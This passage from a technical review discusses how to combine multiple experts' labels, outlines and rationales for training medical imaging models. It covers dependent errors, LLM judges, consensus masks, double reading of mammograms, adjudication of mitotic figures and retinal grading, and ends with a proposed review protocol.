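Torrance (1994) found the same kind of distortion in models that estimate the accuracy of medical tests without a known truth. Observers who shared errors appeared more accurate than they were, and independent observers appeared less accurate than they were. Torrance‐Rynard and Walter (1997), in *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance*, found that the distortion was often fairly small but could be more serious when a disease was rare and the tests gave many false alarms, as in screening. The same would apply to a rare named finding that radiologists tend to over-report.

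Language models that act as judges often share training data and therefore mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three annotators in which a method that assumes independence assigns a probability close to 1 to the wrong label, even with the correct error rate for each annotator.

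They also prove that adding judges does not always help. In one setting, every judge is right more often than chance, but on some cases most of them make the same mistake. A method that assumes independence treats their agreement as strong evidence, so it gets a fixed share of cases wrong however many judges there are. In the same setting, a method that correctly accounts for how the judges' answers depend on one another can bring its error rate close to zero.

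The new method gives each pair of judges a number for how strongly the two tend to answer alike. If this tendency is the same whatever the true label, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the overlap. If it differs between labels, the best rule also depends on which judges agreed. The new method did better than the older ones on three real datasets, where six language models judged the relevance, toxicity or summarisation of text.

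These experiments combined the judges' labels rather than their reasons, and the judges were not clinicians. Applying the method to radiologists would require the same radiologists to read many cases. Four readers form six pairs, and a model that allows for different behaviour on malignant and benign cases needs two values for each pair, or twelve in total.

### Agreement with a standard the annotators helped to make

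Experts usually agree more closely with a combined standard than with one another. Some of this is because voting corrects their errors, but some of it is automatic. *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems* (Farkas and Szarvas, 2008) gives an example from medical coding. Three annotators assigned billing codes for diseases and symptoms to radiology reports, and the majority's codes became the standard. The table shows agreement on the training reports as an F1 score out of 100. The last column compares each set of codes with those from a program that followed the official coding guide.

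| Codes from | Other two annotators | Majority standard | Program based on the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 74.0 and 65.6 | 83.7 | 75.1 |
| Annotator 2 | 74.0 and 70.9 | 88.5 | 78.5 |
| Annotator 3 | 65.6 and 70.9 | 82.0 | 75.5 |
| Majority standard | – | – | 85.6 |

All three annotators agreed with the majority more than with either colleague, but Farkas and Szarvas point out that the annotators' own votes had helped to determine the majority. Even three people who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins would each agree with the group's majority 75% of the time, though they would agree with each other only 50% of the time. The same effect had helped the EEG reviewer whose detection rate fell from 75% to 60% when others set the standard.

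The comparison with the coding guide is better evidence that voting helped, because the annotators did not write the program. The majority's codes matched the program's better than any individual annotator's did. But when Farkas and Szarvas counted only the 45 codes that appear in the standard, the majority's advantage over the best annotator shrank to almost 3 points. They had also added four rules to the program after inspecting reports with the majority's codes, so the program was not completely independent of those codes.

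A model also has an advantage in this kind of test, because it can learn the majority's habits from the training data. The best programs in the study scored about 89 on new reports, compared with 83 to 90 for the annotators, who never saw the majority's codes. Farkas and Szarvas suggest a fairer comparison with a fourth person who studies the majority's codes but has no vote in setting them. The study covered labels, but the same problem arises when developers compare a radiologist's outline with a consensus mask that includes it.

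### Modelling each annotator's masks

*MAGI* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tests several ways of combining annotators' masks within a rationale constraint. Its own method is designed to learn how each annotator draws. A network takes the image, a rough consensus mask and a set of numbers representing one annotator, and predicts the mask that annotator would have drawn. It can therefore fill in masks for annotators who skipped an image.

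Since LIDC-IDRI does not record who drew which outline, the method has to guess. For each image, it pairs the real masks with the most similar generated ones, using each generated mask at most once. A classifier then trains on the labels and on this loss:

explanation loss = sum over annotators of (weight × difference between the generated mask and the saliency map)

The weights add up to 1, and training adjusts them along with the classifier. Zhang, Gu and colleagues intend this to give noisy annotators less influence, but the loss doesn't measure noise. The loss falls whenever weight moves to an annotator whose masks are already close to the model's saliency map. If the model relies on a chest drain and one annotator tends to outline drains, that annotator's weight would tend to rise.

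The main test used 100 training images and 2,400 test images from LIDC-IDRI. The task was to tell nodules from surrounding tissue, not malignant nodules from benign ones.

| Training | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 66.4% | 0.718 |
| One annotator's mask, picked at random | 66.8% | 0.722 |
| Average loss over all the masks | 67.1% | 0.724 |
| Consensus mask | 67.4% | 0.723 |
| RES-G | 68.6% | 0.747 |
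| MAGI | 69.0% | 0.742 |

The consensus mask kept every pixel marked by at least half of the annotators. It beat a single random annotator by only 0.6 points, or about 14 test images, so paying four radiologists to outline each nodule would have brought little benefit here if developers had simply pooled the outlines. MAGI scored 1.6 points higher than the consensus mask, a difference of about 37 images. RES-G, Gao and colleagues' method of blurring mask edges, came within half a point of MAGI's accuracy and had a slightly higher AUC. Much of MAGI's advantage may therefore come from tolerating imprecise edges rather than from using information about the annotators. The results table does not report variation between runs, which could be considerable with only 100 training images.

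The masks were also partly artificial, because Zhang, Gu and colleagues added the same amount of random noise along the edge of every outline to imitate differences between annotators. Random edge errors are among the easiest to correct, and the test did not include annotators who consistently marked the wrong thing.

MAGI reportedly learned the "personalities" of a cautious annotator, who drew small outlines, and an aggressive one, who drew large outlines. But the same radiologist did not necessarily draw the small outlines on every scan, so MAGI may have learned to sort outlines by size instead of recognising individual radiologists.

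Its masks were closer to the reference mask than a simple consensus was, with about 25% less squared error on the lung images. Yet the paper describes the reference as a consensus of the noisy masks, not of the radiologists' original outlines. A better score against it would not establish that MAGI had found the true edge of the nodule. (By that description, a simple consensus should have matched the reference perfectly, so the description may be incomplete.)

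*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) cautions that even a perfect combined mask might only make a model's explanations look better, without improving its decisions.

### Keeping the experts separate

Developers can train a model for each expert and combine the models' outputs, instead of combining the experts' reasons before training. *Different fundus imaging modalities and technical factors in AI screening* (Lim, Bellemo and colleagues, 2020) describes a study by Guan and colleagues that took this approach with labels for diabetic eye disease. Many graders had each labelled a small part of a large collection. Training a model of each grader and taking a weighted average of the predictions worked better than training one model to predict the average grade.

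Rationale constraints give another reason to train a separate model for each expert and combine the outputs afterwards. In the earlier example of two consultants who relied on different measurements, pooling their grades and masks gave a model with weights of 0.375 on each measurement, which was too low. Averaging the predictions of two separate models gives weights of 0.5 on each, which reproduces the consultants' average grade exactly. However, each model learns from only one expert's cases. Sylolypavan and colleagues had 60 cases per consultant, and had to decide afterwards whether to include every consultant's model or only the models of consultants whose grades were learnable.

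Segmentation researchers have gone further, because several outlines of a blurred tumour may all be reasonable. *Probabilistic Modeling of Multi-rater Medical Image Segmentation for Diversity and Personalization* (2025) distinguishes methods that generate a variety of plausible masks for an image, without linking them to particular people, from methods that imitate each expert. With the second kind, a doctor could ask for the outline that a certain colleague would draw. The paper's method learns to do both by modelling how images, experts and masks vary together.

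*ProSona* (2025) classes the Probabilistic U-Net and PHiSeg as methods that generate a variety of masks. ProSona lets a user guide the masks with a written description of an annotator's style, and can also produce masks between two styles. *DiffOSeg* (2025) first learns a consensus among the experts, then adapts it to each one's preferences. This order should help when each expert has outlined only a few images, since the first stage can learn from all the experts' outlines.

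| Approach | What the model produces | What happens to an error made by one expert in four |
|---|---|---|
| Majority mask | One mask | The vote removes it |
| One output per expert | A mask in each expert's style | It stays in that expert's output |
| Distribution over masks | Many plausible masks | It appears in about a quarter of them |

The last column shows what each method should do if it works as intended. A method that faithfully reproduces the variety in the experts' masks also reproduces their mistakes, and it would score well for this on a test that compares its masks with the experts' own. A distribution of masks can still help someone who reviews them, because it shows where the experts would disagree.

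These methods treat the mask as the label. Using them for a rationale constraint takes some care, because an ordinary loss can reduce separate masks to a majority vote. Suppose three of four experts include a pixel, and the loss is the average absolute difference between each mask and the model's saliency s, which runs from 0 to 1. The loss for that pixel is 0.75(1 − s) + 0.25s, which is lowest at s = 1, the majority's answer. This may be why averaging the loss over all the masks gave similar results to using a consensus mask in the lung nodule test. With squared differences, as in the earlier example of a tumour's rim, the model matches the average of the masks instead.

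A loss that preserves different reasons has to let the model match one expert's reasons without matching everyone's. Zhang, Gu and colleagues mention an existing method that uses only the annotation with the smallest loss, though they did not include it in their comparison. If one radiologist outlines a nodule's spiky edge and another outlines an area of mixed texture, this method would let a model rely on either without penalty. But if a third radiologist outlines a chest drain, the model could also rely entirely on the drain without penalty.

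## Second readers and adjudication

Voting and statistical models combine answers that experts have already given. Developers can also ask another expert to review the case, which costs more but can add new information. The studies below tested labels, such as whether to call a woman back after a mammogram, or outlines that served as labels. None of them trained a model with a rationale constraint, but some of these labels, such as a dividing cell or a tiny bleed in the eye, are also findings that doctors cite as reasons for a diagnosis.

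### Four ways to use another expert

In independent double reading, two experts judge every case without seeing each other's answers. This shows how often they disagree, but someone still has to settle the disagreements.

In unblinded double reading, the second expert can see the first one's answer. Her agreement is then weaker evidence, because she may simply have accepted that answer.

In third-expert arbitration, another expert decides the cases on which two readers disagree. The arbiter may see their answers or only the case itself.

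Unlike the LIDC-IDRI radiologists, experts in consensus adjudication discuss each disagreement until they settle on an answer. They can point out what a colleague overlooked and discover that they were using different definitions, but a confident or senior member may sway the rest.

### What a second reading adds

Breast screening provides the most evidence, because European programmes usually have two people read every mammogram, and later diagnoses reveal some of the cancers that both missed. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) analysed the records of 805,206 women in England. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of them for more tests. At least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%, and arbitration cut this to 4.08%. Only the second reader spotted 627 of the 7,055 cancers detected (8.9%). These cancers were smaller on average and more often ductal carcinoma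 in situ, so some might never have caused harm.

Without arbitration, a second reader finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* describes a study of 99,013 Dutch mammograms. The first reading led to 2,928 recalls and detected 616 cancers, and the second reading added 612 recalls and 82 cancers. A dataset that kept every finding reported by either reader would likewise gain both true and false findings.

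Randomised trials have mostly tested whether software can replace one of the readers. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared two readers with one reader helped by software. Of 227 cancers, the pair found 199 and the single reader found 198, but the single reader recalled slightly more women.

A later Swedish trial of about 106,000 women also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women with standard double reading and 1.55 when AI selected which mammograms needed two readers and helped radiologists spot cancers. That difference could be due to chance. Screening detected 73.8% of cancers with standard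 double reading and 80.5% with AI, with equally few false alarms. Standard double reading therefore missed about a quarter of the cancers, although some of those would not have been visible at the time.

### Anchoring and seniority

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined how seeing the first reader's decision affects the second reader, using records of 1.1 million women from 43 English centres. Second readers disagreed with 38.6% of the first reader's recalls when they could not see the decision and 33.0% when they could. When the first reader had not recalled the woman, seeing the decision made almost no difference to how often the second reader disagreed.

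The influence matters because most centres arbitrated only disagreements, so if the second reader copied a false alarm, the woman could be recalled without arbitration. Recall rates after arbitration were slightly higher with unblinded reading (4.16% against 3.96%), and cancer detection did not differ significantly. Part of the difference in recall probably came from the centres themselves, because first readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled more women where reading was unblinded. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study without arbitration, in which blinded pairs detected 83% of cancers and unblinded pairs 76%.

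Experience affects how much one reader influences another. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 11 readers and 83,265 examinations in Scotland, where second readers could choose to see the first opinion. Pairs agreed more when the first reader was more experienced than the second (a correlation of 0.40 between agreement and the difference in years of experience). The records did not show which second readers had looked at the first opinion, but independent reading would not easily explain this pattern.

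Agreement was unrelated to the number of cancers detected, though the study did not count interval cancers. Higher agreement did reduce the workload, with a pair at a kappa of 0.8 sending 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to the arbiter than a pair at 0.4. A dataset manager could easily mistake deference for reliability, since both produce high agreement and few disputes.

An outline on the screen is probably a stronger cue than a recall decision because it also shows the next reader where to look, but these studies did not test that.

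### A third opinion on dividing cells

Pathologists count mitotic figures, which are dividing cells, to judge how aggressive a tumour is. Other cells can look very similar. For *A comprehensive multi-domain dataset for mitotic figure detection* (Aubreville, Wilm and colleagues, 2023), a pathologist searched images of 503 human and canine tumours twice and marked both mitotic figures and lookalikes. A model then searched for figures the pathologist had missed. A second pathologist classified a small picture of each candidate without seeing the existing label, and a third classified only the candidates on which the other two disagreed.

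The two pathologists disagreed on 20% of about 26,000 candidates. The third called 52.5% of the disputed ones mitotic figures and 47.5% lookalikes.

It is tempting to conclude that the third pathologist was guessing, but an expert who was always right would produce the same split if about half the disputed cells were dividing. The disagreement rate doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose every candidate is equally hard and each pathologist is right 88.7% of the time, independently. Two of them will disagree on 20% of candidates. They will also disagree on 20% if 60% of candidates are obvious and the other 40% are so unclear that everyone guesses. The value of a third opinion is very different in the two situations:

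| | Third expert right on disputed cells | Third and fourth experts agree on them |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates equally hard | 89% | 80% |
| 60% obvious, 40% guesswork | 50% | 50% |

A fourth independent reading of the disputed cells would help show whether the answer can be recovered from the image. Agreement near 50% would suggest that it can't. High agreement would be some evidence that it can, though two experts can make the same mistake.

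The results for individual tumour types make pure guessing unlikely. The third pathologist accepted 22% of disputed cells in soft tissue sarcoma but 70% in mast cell tumours. With roughly 600 to 700 disputed cells in each group, coin tosses would have given rates much closer to 50% in both. The images evidently influenced the decisions, but the pathologist may have been applying a personal threshold rather than recognising signs that a cell was dividing.

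Another team might also settle the same disputes differently. Bertram, Veta and colleagues (2020), in *Are pathologist-defined labels reproducible?*, relabelled a public collection of breast cancer images. In the original project, two pathologists had searched the images and a panel of two more had judged the disputed cells. In the new one, two pathologists classified the candidates independently and resolved their disagreements together. Of the 2,312 cells labelled as mitotic figures in at least one team's final set, only 1,239 (53.6%) had that label in both sets.

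A model trained and tested on the original labels had an F1 of 0.549, compared with 0.735 for one trained and tested on the new labels. Bertram and colleagues take the higher score as a sign that the new labels were more consistent. But the model trained on the new labels scored only 0.555 when tested against the original ones. The improvement therefore depended largely on which team's labels were used for testing, and the scores cannot show which team was right more often.

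Settling some disputes requires evidence from outside the image. Bertram and colleagues mention a special stain that highlights dividing cells, so researchers can label them while relying much less on a pathologist's visual judgment. If no such test exists, labeling some cells "uncertain" is more honest than adopting a third expert's choice.

### What discussion corrected in eye photographs

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied consensus adjudication for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. Three retina specialists independently graded photographs on a five-point scale from "none" to "proliferative", then reviewed every photograph they disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

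Judged against that consensus, the individual specialists detected between 74% and 82% of cases of moderate or worse disease. Their majority vote detected 88.1%, so only discussion recovered the other 11.9% (25 of 210 photographs). Discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 of 1,813 photographs, raising 97 and lowering 16. The vote seems to have failed mainly when one specialist saw something the other two missed.

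Krause and colleagues also compared the consensus with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, and a retina specialist recorded a likely cause for each of the 193 differences. The most common were:

- missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels (36%);
- artefacts in the image, such as dust on the lens (20%);
- confusion between a microaneurysm and a haemorrhage (16%).

These are errors in reasons, because an ophthalmologist who mistook a speck of dust for a lesion cited a finding that was not there and gave the wrong grade as a result. The vote was too severe in most artefact cases and too mild in nearly all cases of missed microaneurysms. Dust can appear in the same place in many photographs from one camera, so mistaking it for a lesion is also a systematic error that a model could learn.

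Discussion also revealed that the specialists defined swelling at the centre of the retina differently. Some had counted fatty deposits up to twice as far from the centre as others did. More votes would not have revealed this difference. The specialists agreed on the shorter distance and reassessed the photographs.

The effect of adjudication on the model is harder to isolate. Krause and colleagues trained the model on more than 1.6 million photographs without adjudicated grades and used 3,737 adjudicated photographs only to choose settings, such as input image size. On a separate adjudicated test set, its AUC for moderate or worse disease was 0.986, up from 0.942 for an earlier model. But the new model also had more training data, sharper images and a newer design, and the researchers did not compare it with a model tuned on ordinary grades.

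Higher-resolution images improved the AUC for detecting mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984 when models were scored against the adjudicated consensus, but by less than 0.01 when they were scored against the majority vote. In the smallest images, a microaneurysm could occupy one pixel or less. The majority vote missed many microaneurysms, so detecting them did little to improve a model's score, and a developer relying on that standard might have kept the smaller images. A small set of carefully checked rationales could similarly help developers choose the strength of a constraint, even if most of the training rationales had only one reader.

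### Findings that both readers miss

Arbitration and discussion usually start with a disagreement. Suppose 1,000 scans each contain one real finding and each reader misses 10% of them. If their misses are independent, both miss 1%. If the second reader misses half of what the first missed, both miss 5%:

| | Both report it | Only one reports it | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 810 | 180 | 10 |
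| Second reader misses half of the first's misses | 850 | 100 | 50 |

An adjudicator who is always right still never sees the cases in the last column. When readers tend to miss the same findings, they also disagree less, so the process looks more reliable even though it misses five times as many findings.

Norwegian data suggest that two readers' misses overlap in practice. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women whose mammograms were read independently by two radiologists. If either reader scored a mammogram as suspicious, the case went to a consensus discussion. Of the 3,024 screen-detected cancers, both readers flagged 2,327 and one reader flagged the other 697. If the readers were equally good and their misses were independent, these figures would imply that both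 missed only about 50 visible cancers.

But 735 women whose mammograms both readers had scored as negative developed interval cancers. Most of these cancers had probably been invisible or had not yet formed. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which 20–25% of interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram to experts who knew where to look. At that rate, both readers missed roughly 150 to 180 visible cancers, about three times as many as expected if their errors were independent. The comparison is rough, because hindsight makes a faint sign easier to see.

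Discussion can also lead readers to dismiss a correct suspicion. Another 117 interval cancers occurred in women whose cases had reached the consensus meeting but who were not recalled. Their rate was 3.9 per 1,000, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 among women whom both readers had scored as negative. In 89% of the dismissed cases only one reader had been suspicious, so one reader's suspicion was still somewhat informative even after colleagues had overruled it. Datasets should therefore keep each reader's original answer alongside the final one.

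To estimate how often readers share a miss, developers need someone to check a random sample of the cases on which the readers agreed. Suppose the 1,000 findings are spread over 10,000 scans, the second row of the table applies and there are no false alarms. The readers will agree that 9,050 scans are clear, and 50 of those will contain a missed finding. A random sample of 500 of the 9,050 would include only about three of those 50, so sampling can reveal that readers share misses but will leave most of the misses uncorrected. Even if a fresh reader finds nothing in a sample of 300, the true rate of shared misses could plausibly be as high as 1%, or about 90 scans.

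A model can make the search more efficient. In the relabelling project, a model found thousands of extra candidates, and when the pathologists reviewed them, the number of mitotic figures rose from 1,898 to 1,999. But a model trained on the readers' labels may have learned to overlook what they overlook, so developers need the random sample as well. That sample should include findings that both readers reported, since both may have mistaken the same speck of dust for a lesion.

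### The cost of rereading and the value of clearer instructions

Posso, Carles and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, estimated costs for 28,636 women screened in Barcelona. Staff costs for reading were about €8.90 per mammogram with two readers and €4.30 with one, in 2010 prices. The higher figure includes consensus or arbitration, which 5.6% of cases needed. Double reading found 148 cancers, compared with an estimated 137 for the first reader alone. Including further tests, each extra cancer detected cost €16,684.

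Rationales will probably take longer to check than labels, because drawing an outline or writing an explanation takes longer than choosing "recall" or "no recall". Developers may therefore gain more from preventing errors than from checking for them.

*Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) compared three kinds of instructions for 864 annotators, who outlined surgical instruments in 14,040 images. The annotators received brief text, longer text, or the longer text with example pictures. Longer text alone brought no measurable benefit. Adding pictures cut severe errors, where an outline missed the instrument completely, by 14% to 52%, depending on the company that supplied the annotators. When annotators did find the instrument, their outlines were not significantly better than with the brief text. The pictures seem to have helped people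 recognise what to mark, especially in difficult images, more than they helped them trace its edge.

A follow-up, *Quality Assured* (2024), compared better instructions with annotation companies' own quality checks. Even when the checkers had the longer instructions, checking did not change the typical Dice score at two of the four companies and improved it by less than 2% at the others. Unchecked annotators whose instructions included pictures did far better than checked annotators with poorer instructions, so checking apparently adds little if the checker doesn't know what counts as correct.

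These annotators were not clinicians, and an instrument is easier to define than a reason for a diagnosis. Annotators may need examples more for rationales, though. A picture could show whether an outline should include a nodule's spikes, or how dust differs from a microaneurysm. Other researchers often cannot check what annotators were told. Rädsch and colleagues found that 76% of recent competitions at a major medical imaging conference had not reported their instructions.

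### Reviewing reasons as well as labels

Most of these procedures send a case for review only when the labels differ. Two readers may both grade an eye as "moderate", one because of a haemorrhage and the other because of a speck of dust that looks like a haemorrhage. The labels match, so nobody reviews the case, and the dust enters the training data as a reason for the grade.

A protocol for rationales therefore has to compare labels and reasons separately. The protocol below combines lessons from the studies above, but none of them tested it as a whole.

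1. Write instructions with pictures of typical, borderline and misleading cases, and revise them after a small trial.
2. Have two experts read each case independently, in different random orders. Each gives a label, marks every listed finding as present, absent or unclear, and says which findings or regions support the label.
3. Compare the labels and the reasons, and choose the next step from the table below.
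4. Give disputed cases to a third expert, who records her own reading before she sees the other two. Remove names and job titles, and mix in some undisputed cases so that she cannot assume every case is contentious.
5. Let her accept both reasons, one or neither, or decide that the case cannot be settled. Keep all the original answers.

| Labels | Reasons | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | Accept them, but review a random sample |
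| Agree | Differ | Ask each reader whether the other's reason also holds, and send any rejected reason to the third expert |
| Disagree | Agree | Check whether the readers use different definitions or thresholds |
| Disagree | Differ | Settle the findings before the label |

Developers need to decide in advance what counts as a difference between two readers. Readers conflict if one marks a named finding as present and the other marks it as absent, but they may not conflict if they cite different findings, since both can be valid. A fixed Dice threshold for outlines would send too many small lesions for review, so it is better to check whether both outlines mark the same structure. A person will probably have to read the written reasons to compare them.

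The extra work can be considerable. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the readers disagree on 100 labels, and their reasons differ in 180 of the other 900. If they accept each other's reasons in half of those 180, the other 90 go to the third expert. A 5% sample of the 720 cases with full agreement adds 36. The third expert then reads up to 226 cases instead of 100. Developers who cannot do this for a whole dataset could follow Krause and colleagues and adjudicate a small part of it, then use that part for tuning and testing.

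The training loss should also reflect the outcome of the review. If the third expert accepts two different reasons, the model should be able to use either without penalty. If she cannot decide whether a region is relevant, developers can leave it out of the constraint and train on the label alone, since forcing a choice would constrain the model on a question the experts had not resolved.
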